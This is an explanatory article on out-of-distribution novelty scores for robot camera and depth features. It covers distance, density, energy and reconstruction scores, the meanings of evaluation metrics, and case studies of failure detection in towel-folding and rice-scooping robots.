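# Out-of-distribution scores on the camera and depth features of robots

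## What does an out-of-distribution score on a robot's camera measure?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on a robot compares the current camera images with a stock of familiar ones and raises an alarm when the difference is large. It measures that difference with a novelty score, a single number per frame that should rise as the frame becomes less like the familiar images. Engineers want this score because neural networks work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail without warning on others. Many robots now depend on these networks to recognise objects or to turn camera images directly into movements. A network that chooses the movements is called the robot's policy.

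Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of OOD data. Researchers often leave the meaning implicit, and it varies with the application.

### From a camera frame to an alarm

A kitchen robot that folds towels might have learned its policy from recorded demonstrations in which every towel was white or grey, the same lamp lit the table, and nothing else lay on it. One frame from its camera, at 640 by 480 pixels, holds 921,600 numbers (three colour values per pixel). An encoder, which is a neural network or part of one, turns the frame into a much shorter list of numbers called a feature, or embedding. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose encoders in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, and the better ones produced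 features of 512 to 1,536 numbers. They included CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

The encoder *E* turns each new frame *x* into a feature *z* = *E*(*x*). The monitor compares *z* with a reference set *R*, the stored features of familiar frames, to compute a novelty score *s*(*z*; *R*), and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. The score might be the distance from *z* to its nearest neighbours in *R*, or an estimate of how sparse the features in *R* are around *z*.

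The threshold comes from a calibration set of additional familiar data, usually from rollouts (complete attempts at the task) that succeeded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 50 familiar rollouts in simulation, or of only 10 on a real robot. Roughly one familiar rollout in twenty should then set off the alarm. For its feature-based scores, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used the same successful rollouts as both reference set and calibration set. This required scoring each rollout only against the others, because a rollout compared with its own frames would look more familiar than it is.

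Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran a pipeline of this kind on a real two-armed robot. A feature extractor processes images from several cameras, and a network combines the resulting features with readings of the robot's own state to produce one score. The threshold varies during the rollout. The training data for one task, cleaning up a spill, contained only white and grey towels. Given a green towel, the robot typically failed, though it could still succeed.

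### Why the comparison uses features

If the lamp over the folding table dims and every colour value in the frame falls by 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the straight-line distance between the old frame and the new one, taken over all 921,600 values, is 20 × √921,600 = 19,200. If the lamp stays bright and someone puts a corkscrew on the table, covering 60 by 60 pixels and changing each of their 10,800 values by 100, the distance is 100 × √10,800, or about 10,400. By this measure, slightly dimmer light changes the frame nearly twice as much as a metal object in the robot's way. Sliding the towel a hand's width to the left could produce a larger distance than either.

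The general reason, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that distances and probability distributions are hard to model for inputs with as many dimensions as an image. Models that estimate the probability of the pixels directly can also rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

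A good encoder places images with similar content near one another, so distances between features tend to be more informative. But the score then depends on which information the encoder keeps. If the feature vector is the same with and without the corkscrew in the image, no score computed from that vector can detect the corkscrew.

### Familiar relative to what?

A frame is out of distribution only relative to a reference set. Adding a hundred evening recordings to the set makes the dim kitchen ordinary. A grey towel that the policy folds perfectly well becomes novel if the grey towels are removed from the set. The encoder's earlier training doesn't determine whether a frame is novel either. CLIP may have processed thousands of pictures of corkscrews, but a corkscrew is still new relative to a reference set of bare tables.

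Even when the reference set is fixed, someone has to decide where the distribution ends. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of increasingly distorted brightness. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of distortion. These figures don't show at what point the images leave the distribution. The paper concludes that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution, and that anyone who builds an OOD test set makes a subjective choice.

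### The dim lamp and the corkscrew

The two disturbances in the kitchen are examples of the two kinds of shift that the literature distinguishes. A covariate shift changes how the scene looks but not its relevant content, while a semantic shift changes what the scene contains. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both formally for an image *x* with a label *y*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes (*P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) ≠ *P*<sub>test</sub>(*x*)), but the relation between image and label does not (*P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *P*<sub>test</sub>(*y*|*x*)). Under semantic shift, the test labels never occur in training, so *P*<sub>train</sub>(*y*) = 0 for each of them.

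The dim lamp is a covariate shift, since the object is still a towel and the correct fold hasn't changed. The corkscrew is a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so both can occur at once, as in the third case, a corkscrew on a dimly lit table. The novelty score for that frame is a single number, so an operator has to look at the image to tell whether the light or the object made it high.

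Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on which labels matter. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class for it, but if the network actually learned to tell animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unusual animal. Similarly, the green towel is a covariate shift if the relevant category is "towel", and a semantic one if the categories were "white towel" and "grey towel".

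Researchers disagree about whether a covariate shift should trigger an alarm. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) observed that earlier work either dropped such images from the tests or counted them as OOD. They proposed instead a detector that tolerates changed appearance and reacts only to new content. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used type of benchmark for image classifiers, includes that setting beside the standard one. Keser and colleagues want their driving monitor to catch both changes in appearance, such as fog, and unknown objects. An alarm at the dim lamp, given the same frame and score, is therefore a correct detection in one evaluation and an error in another.

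### Three events behind one alarm

So far the alarm has been judged only on whether it detects unfamiliar images. Most people who install a monitor care more about what happens next.

Someone using the score may want to know whether the perception output is wrong. For example, the robot's vision software might place the edge of a grey towel four centimetres from where it really is. Guérin and colleagues call an input that leads to a wrong output "out of model scope". They note that this is different from being out of distribution, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and may misread a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set usually contains images that the trained classifier gets wrong. A robot at work has no correct labels to check against, so a monitor must infer the error. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for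 Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys ways to do this, including a second network that learns from past mistakes to predict the first network's accuracy.

Someone using the score may instead want to know whether the task fails. Agia and colleagues define failure as not completing the task within the time allowed. A robot that misjudges where the towel's edge is may still succeed, because the gripper is wide enough to close on the cloth anyway. The towel can also slip out of the gripper under the usual lamp, on a bare table, after every frame has looked normal. A policy that maps images straight to movements may have no separate perception output, so only the familiarity of the image and the outcome of the task can be judged.

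A novelty score computed on camera features measures the first of these events, unfamiliarity, and is only a proxy for the other two. Agia and colleagues describe such scores as not "policy aware" because they indicate that a state is unusual but not how the policy behaves there. The literature often conflates these events. *PREFAIL* (2026), for instance, describes a clustering method that flags observations far from the familiar clusters "as failures".

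### Metrics, and two opposite meanings of "false positive"

The choice of event decides what counts as a mistake, and here the vocabulary sets a trap. Suppose the towel robot makes 200 attempts, half of them in the familiar kitchen and half with a dim lamp, a corkscrew or both. To keep the counting simple, the monitor scores only the first frame of each attempt. These invented counts show what might happen:

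| First frame | Folded, no alarm | Folded, alarm | Failed, no alarm | Failed, alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar | 14 | 56 | 6 | 24 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 25 | 25 | 200 |

Benchmarks for OOD images usually treat familiar images as the positive class. A true positive is then a familiar frame that the monitor accepts, and a false positive is an unfamiliar frame that it accepts. The standard metric is FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. The table uses that threshold, since 95 of the 100 familiar frames raised no alarm. The monitor also accepted 14 + 6 = 20 of the 100 unfamiliar frames, so FPR95, the share of unfamiliar frames that it missed, is 20%. The false-alarm rate on familiar frames is 5% for every method, because the threshold is set to accept 95% of them.

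*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used this definition when it reported that its method cut the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. The method reduced the number of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar about eightfold, but did not change the number of needless stops. A roboticist could easily misread the result as a drop in needless stops.

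Papers on robot failure treat a failed rollout as the positive class. Agia and colleagues count a rollout with an alarm at any moment as a true positive if it fails and a false positive if it succeeds. Xu and colleagues likewise describe false positives as "successes marked as failures". On the same 200 attempts, 60 of the 150 successes triggered an alarm, so the false-positive rate is 40%. The true-negative rate (TNR), the share of successes that triggered no alarm, is 60%. The true-positive rate is 50%, because 25 of the 50 failures triggered an alarm.

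Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. The monitor's balanced accuracy is (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5% for detecting unfamiliar frames but 55% for detecting failures, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, also falls, from 80 of 85 alarms for unfamiliar frames to 25 of 85 for failures. Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, which weights the true-positive rate by the share of successes and the true-negative rate by the share of failures. Here that is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 60% = 52.5%.

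Two other metrics, AUROC and AUPR, do not require choosing a single threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance. When it compares familiar with unfamiliar images, AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, as long as the sign of the score is switched too. An AUROC for failed against successful rollouts measures something different and can be much lower. AUPR summarises how precision varies with the share of positives found, and it depends on how common positives are in the test data.

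For a monitor that runs throughout a rollout, papers on failure detection also report the detection time, which is the moment of the first alarm. Without it, an alarm that sounds after the towel has hit the floor still counts as a true positive, and the delay goes unreported. Any frame in a rollout can trigger the alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame usually means a higher rate per rollout.

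The split between image benchmarks and robot papers has exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the OOD image as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for finding strange objects on roads, does the same pixel by pixel. Keser and colleagues test on images from that benchmark but define FPR95 with the familiar image as the positive class.

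## How do distance and density scores work?

Distance scores measure how far a new feature lies from the reference features, or from a few points that represent them. Density scores estimate how crowded the reference features are around the new feature. Each score has a fitting step, which an engineer runs once on the reference set, and a runtime step, which the robot repeats for every frame. In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more novel feature. Several of the papers that introduced these scores use the opposite sign, so a high value means "familiar".

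### The Mahalanobis distance

The fitting step computes the mean μ of the reference features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. At runtime, the score of a new feature *z* is

*d*(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)].

Without Σ⁻¹, this would be the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the mean. Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar frames hardly vary.

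Suppose a feature has two numbers, with mean zero and covariance diag(4, 0.04), so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. The point (2, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(2²/4) = 1, and the point (0, 1) has a distance of √(1²/0.04) = 5. Their Euclidean distances are 2 and 1, which reverses the ranking. The Mahalanobis ranking is the useful one if the first number follows the position of the towel, which differs in every demonstration, and the second follows the height of the table in the image, which almost never changes.

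The formula treats the reference set as a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud. In a Gaussian, the squared distance equals the negative logarithm of the density, up to constants, so the score measures both distance and density. For frames that follow the fitted Gaussian, the squared distance equals the number of dimensions in the feature, on average. An ordinary frame with a 1,056-number feature therefore scores about √1,056, or 32.

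### Tasks with distinct phases

Suppose the towel robot's feature were a single number, near −3 while the gripper approaches the flat towel and near +3 while it carries the folded one. The reference set has 100 frames spread evenly from −3.5 to −2.5 and another 100 from 2.5 to 3.5, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3. A frame at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible score, even though the nearest reference frame is 2.5 away. A frame at +3, in the middle of a cluster, scores about 1.

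Most manipulation tasks have phases like these, and a frame that falls between them in feature space may show trouble a monitor should catch, such as a towel dangling from one corner. Real demonstrations usually include some frames between phases, but a single Gaussian also covers the surrounding space, where there are no demonstration frames.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a version for image classifiers that allows several clusters. The fitting step computes a separate mean μ<sub>*c*</sub> for each class *c*, and one covariance matrix Σ from the deviations of all images from their own class mean. At runtime the score is the squared distance to the closest class:

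*s*(*z*) = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*z* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ<sub>*c*</sub>).

Treating the two phases as classes shrinks the shared standard deviation in the example to 0.29, which puts the midpoint more than 10 standard deviations from either mean. This requires phase labels, which recorded demonstrations seldom include, so an engineer would have to add them by hand or find them by clustering.

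For classifiers, Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as those from a standard classifier's output layer. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. They tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The plain score rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's highest class probability. The method rejected 96.4% only after they slightly adjusted the input pixels and used a weighted combination of scores from several layers.

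A further variant deals with directions that carry no useful information. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit the class Gaussians as before, plus one background Gaussian with mean μ<sub>0</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>0</sub> to all the data without labels. The relative Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the closest class minus the squared distance to the background:

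*s*(*z*) = min<sub>*c*</sub> *d*<sub>*c*</sub>²(*z*) − *d*<sub>0</sub>²(*z*).

Ren and colleagues developed the relative score after splitting the ordinary score into contributions from separate directions, with CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object) as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, unfamiliar images lay clearly further out. Both sets scored alike in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum hid the difference. Subtracting the background score cancels most of that sum, and AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. With CLIP features and no further training, AUROC on the same test rose from 0.714 to 0.818. The gain disappeared for a vision transformer (a common type of image network) that they had fine-tuned on the familiar classes, where the ordinary score reached 0.944 and the relative score 0.931.

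The relative score is useless for a robot whose reference set isn't divided into classes. The whole set is then treated as one class, so the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are identical and every frame scores zero.

### Nearest neighbours and cluster centres

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the reference distribution. To fit one, we store the reference features. At runtime, the score is the distance from the new feature to its *k*-th closest reference feature, where *k* is chosen in advance. In the two-phase example, with *k* = 1, the midpoint scores 2.5 and a frame at +3 scores less than 0.01.

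Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made nearest-neighbour distance a standard method for image classifiers. They divide each feature by its length, *z̃* = *z*/‖*z*‖, and use the Euclidean distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour as the score, *s*(*z*) = ‖*z̃* − *z̃*<sub>(*k*)</sub>‖. They chose *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, from candidates between 1 and 5,000. Part of their case against using a Gaussian was a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that the features of each class follow a normal distribution.

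Other papers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. When all features have length one, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same ranking, because ‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*). *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a cosine check on a real robot arm that sweeps up rubbish and puts pens in a mug. At each step, the system compares the policy's current embedding with those of its training observations, and asks a human expert for guidance if the similarity falls below a threshold. The paper's printed formula takes the minimum similarity over the training set, which would select the least similar observation, but a nearest-neighbour check needs the maximum.

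Comparing a frame with every stored feature costs memory and time. A cheaper option is to replace the stored features with a few representative points, as in the score that Xu and colleagues call PCA-kmeans. It comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. Xu and colleagues describe the recipe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference features vary most and keeps only those. The *k*-means algorithm then places 64 centres among the shortened features, so that each feature is close to one of them. At runtime the monitor shortens the new feature in the same way and takes the Euclidean distance to the nearest centre:

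*s*(*z*) = min<sub>*j*</sub> ‖*P*ᵀ(*z* − μ) − *m*<sub>*j*</sub>‖,

where the columns of *P* are the directions kept and *m*<sub>*j*</sub> are the centres.

With two centres at −3 and +3, this score handles the empty midpoint correctly. But before the score is computed, the PCA step discards anything new that appears only in directions where familiar frames barely vary. In the first worked example, keeping only the direction of largest variance drops the second number, so the point (0, 1), which is five standard deviations out, lands exactly on the mean.

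None of these scores accounts for the order of events. If the towel slips from the gripper and lands flat, the frame may look like the start of the task, and its feature will have close neighbours in a reference set that includes every phase of the task. A monitor can avoid this by comparing each frame only with reference frames from the same phase.

### Mixtures and flows

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, *p*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> π<sub>*j*</sub> N(*z*; μ<sub>*j*</sub>, Σ<sub>*j*</sub>). It needs no labels and is usually fitted by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how much each frame belongs to each Gaussian and recomputing the weights, means and covariances. The runtime score is −log *p*(*z*). A mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and +3 gives the midpoint a density close to zero, so its score is high.

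Each Gaussian in the mixture can have its own shape, which the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance doesn't allow, but this means fitting many more numbers. A single covariance matrix for a feature of length 1,056 has 558,096 distinct entries, and ten such matrices have more than five million. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that mixtures have worked on small image collections, with changes to how the network is trained. At that time, nobody had made them work for existing networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

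A normalizing flow is more flexible still. It is a neural network that learns an invertible map *g* from features to standard Gaussian noise. Fitting adjusts the network until the reference features look like noise after the map. The density of a new feature is then

log *p*(*z*) = log N(*g*(*z*); 0, *I*) + log |det ∂*g*/∂*z*|,

where the last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around *z*. The score is again −log *p*(*z*). In a small test on features of CIFAR images, Ren and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.761 with a flow for each class, and 0.783 after subtracting a background flow. The relative Mahalanobis score reached 0.810 on the same benchmark, so the extra flexibility did not pay off there.

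The correction term is the difficult part in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues work with observations of 4,176 and 6,732 numbers on their real robot, and they introduced a score called logpZO that leaves the term out. To fit it, they pair an observation *O* with random noise *Z*, pick a number *s* between 0 and 1, and train a network *f* to predict *Z* − *O* from the blend *O* + *s*(*Z* − *O*). At runtime the network takes one step from the observation towards noise, and the score is the squared length of the result:

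*Ẑ* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0),  *s*(*O*) = ‖*Ẑ*‖².

The reasoning behind logpZO is that *Ẑ* resembles ordinary Gaussian noise for a familiar observation and is longer for a strange one. But *Ẑ* is computed in a single step from *s* = 0, where the network receives the observation and no information about the noise. If the noise in training is independent of the observation, as is usual, the best possible prediction of *Z* − *O* is −*O*, because the noise averages zero. For familiar observations *Ẑ* should then be close to zero, and its length is the error the network makes in reproducing its own input. In that case logpZO is closer to a reconstruction score than to a density. It can still be a good novelty score, since the threshold comes from calibration data and doesn't depend on *Ẑ* resembling Gaussian noise.

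### Too many dimensions and too few frames

The Mahalanobis formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. If each frame is a vector of 1,056 numbers, the inverse doesn't exist with 1,056 or fewer reference frames, because there is at least one direction in which the frames don't vary.

A somewhat larger set gives an inverse, but an inaccurate one. Suppose familiar features have a variance of 1 in each of the 1,056 directions, and the engineer fits the matrix to 2,112 independent frames. The estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The score divides by these estimates, so in the worst direction a squared deviation counts nearly 12 times as much as it should. This error doesn't show up in the frames used for the fit, because their squared distances average 1,056 regardless of how many there are. New frames of the same kind average about twice that. A threshold chosen on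 the fitted frames would flag nearly all of the new ones, which is a good reason to keep the calibration set separate.

The number of frames in a video dataset overstates how much data it holds, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Sixty 15-second demonstrations at ten frames a second give 9,000 frames, but the light, the position of the table and the exact type of towel change only between demonstrations, so the set holds at most 60 independent examples of each. As a result, the estimated variance in many directions in feature space reflects little more than camera noise, and a new demonstration that differs slightly in one of those directions gets an enormous score.

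Near-identical frames distort the other scores too. Most of a reference frame's 50 nearest neighbours come from the few seconds of video around it, so its score is close to zero and any threshold based on such scores is too strict. Long pauses pull *k*-means centres towards them and add weight to one part of a mixture. Thinning out the video helps, and so does leaving out a frame's own rollout when scoring it, as Agia and colleagues did.

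Shrinkage makes the covariance matrix itself more stable. It blends the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ<sub>shrunk</sub> = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / *D*) *I*,

where *D* is the number of dimensions and α lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, α = 0.2 raises the smallest estimated variance from 0.09 to 0.27, and the worst exaggeration falls from nearly 12 times to less than 4. At α = 1 the score is just Euclidean distance on a different scale. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data, but its formula assumes independent frames, so near-copies can lead it to shrink too little.

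Robust estimates reduce the effect of bad frames in the reference set. The Minimum Covariance Determinant method searches for the subset of frames, typically just over half, that fills the smallest volume, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset. A few frames with a hand in front of the camera then can't inflate the covariance. But the method uses fewer frames, so it doesn't help when there are too few to begin with. It can also fail on a task with phases. If 60% of the frames in the two-phase example sat at −3 and 40% at +3, the chosen subset would lie entirely in the larger cluster, and the whole second phase would score as highly abnormal.

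### Dividing by the feature's length

A Gaussian may fit the features badly even with plenty of data, and Müller and Hein attributed much of the poor fit to the length ‖*z*‖ of the feature vector. If features with about a thousand numbers followed the fitted Gaussians, their lengths would barely vary within a class. In many image classifiers, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Long features then scored as novel and short ones as familiar, regardless of what the image showed.

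Mahalanobis++ changes the Mahalanobis score only by dividing every feature vector by its length, both when fitting the means and covariance and at runtime. For one strong classifier, SwinV2-B, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar (FPR95) from 58.2% to 31.3% on a carefully cleaned test set. Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 ImageNet models tested. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produces features of similar length.

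### A robot that scoops rice

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the single-Gaussian score, the Mahalanobis distance, can help decide when a person should take over from a robot. The robot arm moves rice from a full bowl to an empty one. A person watches it, takes over when it seems likely to fail, and then hands control back. The recorded corrections are added to the training data.

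They computed the score on the embeddings the policy uses, which total 1,056 numbers: two image embeddings of 512 each and two robot-pose embeddings of 16 each. For each of five policies, they encoded its training data and fitted the mean and covariance with the Minimum Covariance Determinant method. The recordings left out pauses, which removes some near-duplicates.

The weakest policy, trained on 20 demonstrations, moved an average of 4 grams of rice in 45 seconds and had the highest average distance. An ordinary frame should score about 32 with this many dimensions. In one trial, the weakest policy's score peaked at about 160, about five times that, at around 25 seconds, when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. Two stronger policies began the same trial close to normal, at about 40, and stayed far below the weakest policy's peak.

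The distance explained much less among good policies. The best one, trained partly on takeovers, moved 49 grams, and a policy trained on 60 complete demonstrations moved 41, yet their distances were similar. Both distances also peaked near the end of the trial, probably because the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the score reveals states such as being stuck better than it predicts how well the task will go. They also observed that it stays almost constant while the view doesn't change, so a robot that freezes in a familiar position would presumably go unnoticed.

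The comparison between policies needs some caution because each policy has its own encoder and covariance matrix, so the distances are not on a common scale. The 20-demonstration policy was also fitted on the smallest complete set of demonstrations, and having too few frames in the fit inflates the scores of new ones. The paper gives no frame counts, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from this. The paper also sets no threshold. The operator decided every takeover by eye, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

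### Does any one score win?

On image benchmarks the ranking changes from study to study. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Even there, Mahalanobis was better on three of the five test sets and lost on average because it accepted most of the unfamiliar images in the other two. Müller and Hein found the opposite order on ImageNet:

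| Score | Average FPR95, 44 ImageNet models | Average FPR95, 8 CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.1% |

Mahalanobis++ has the best average in both columns, but it was the best method for only 30 of the 44 ImageNet models.

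Some of the test sets used for such rankings are faulty. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 images from each of the common "unfamiliar" sets for ImageNet. In one set of photographs of places, 59.5% of the images contained an object from a familiar class. A detector that accepts such an image as familiar is right, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaned set called NINCO, the set on which SwinV2-B improved so much.

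They also made a set of simple synthetic images, called unit tests, to probe for weaknesses that might matter in practice. Any detector should reject a plain black image, but many did not, and methods that did well on natural photographs were especially prone to fail. Müller and Hein explain this for the Mahalanobis distance: an image with little variation often activates the network weakly, which gives a short feature and a low score. They counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on three different models, while Mahalanobis++ failed none. A covered lens or a dead camera produces images like these, so the results are a strong argument for normalising on a robot, and the tests are an easy check to run on any score.

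In the broadest recent comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ranked 22 scores on two kinds of network. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar ones. For convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on the near group, and scores that compare features with class centres or decision boundaries did best on the more distant groups. For fine-tuned vision transformers, scores that measure what a low-dimensional summary of the feature leaves out were among the best at every distance. They also cite a study of 21 scores on 56 ImageNet models in which no score was best overall.

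In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparisons, Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance 93% of the time on the main convolutional network and 61% on transformers, but it rarely reached the top group on these small image collections. On ImageNet it won most often, but in only 34% of cases. Projecting features onto their main directions before scoring also improved the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but not enough to reach the top group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of a network's features alone. This worked between closely related convolutional networks, but on ImageNet models and vision transformers it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

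Little of this transfers directly to a robot policy. All these rankings come from image classification, and many of the leading scores need classes or class probabilities, which a policy that outputs movements doesn't have. The 22 scores also don't include plain nearest neighbours, one of the easiest scores to use without classes.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on robots by how well they separated failed rollouts from successful ones. In simulation, logpZO was among the best three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons and PCA-kmeans in 3. On the real robot the gap was smaller, with logpZO among the best three in 9 of 12 comparisons and PCA-kmeans in 7. The nine scores did not include the Mahalanobis distance or plain nearest neighbours, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned score is worth the extra training.

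## How do energy and reconstruction scores work?

Energy and reconstruction scores need no stored features at runtime, whereas distance and density scores compare a new feature with stored features or a summary of them. An energy score is calculated from the outputs of a classifier, which the robot may already be running. A reconstruction score measures how badly a network reproduces its input. The network has learned to reproduce familiar inputs, so it should reproduce unfamiliar ones badly.

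### Energy from a classifier

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to give class probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total itself as a novelty score:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)/*T*),

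where *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the logit for class *i* and the temperature *T* is usually 1. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed.

Suppose the classes are towel, mug and spoon. Logits of (8, 1, 0) give an energy of −log(*e*⁸ + *e*¹ + *e*⁰), or about −8.0. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give about −2.4, which is higher and therefore more novel. The older score, softmax confidence, is the highest class probability. It ranks these two inputs the same way, but it depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level:

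| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---:|---:|
| (8, 1, 0) | 99.9% | −8.0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | −2.4 |
| (3, −4, −5) | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| (8, 7, 6) | 66.5% | −8.4 |

The third input looks only faintly like a towel but even less like anything else, so the classifier's confidence is high, but so is the energy. The fourth could be a towel draped over a mug. Both objects are familiar, and only the choice between them is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

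Switching from confidence to energy cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, *energy ood* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the paper's code release, lists an FPR95 of 73.6% for energy and 54.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. Further training lowered energy's FPR95 to 47.6% on CIFAR-100 and 3.3% on CIFAR-10. This training penalises high energy on familiar images and low energy on a large collection of unrelated ones, so it requires unfamiliar images in advance.

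Liu and colleagues argue that energy is lower where the training data is denser, because training lowers the energy of familiar images. But the usual classification loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the energy by 5. The link with density therefore isn't guaranteed and needs to be tested on each classifier.

### Which robot networks have an energy?

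Energy suits the parts of a robot that assign classes. An object detector produces logits for each box it draws, and a segmentation network produces them for each pixel. In *Dream-Box* (2025), a detector computes an energy for each object and passes it to a small network that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar objects. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) points out that methods that rely on the known classes confuse unknown objects with background and mistake parts of known objects for unknown ones.

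An energy score could fail to flag the corkscrew on the towel robot's table. The detector might draw no box around it, which would leave no energy to compute. Or the detector's training data might have included corkscrews, in which case the energy will be low even though none of the towel demonstrations contained one. The energy measures how familiar an object is to the detector, which may have a very different training set from the policy.

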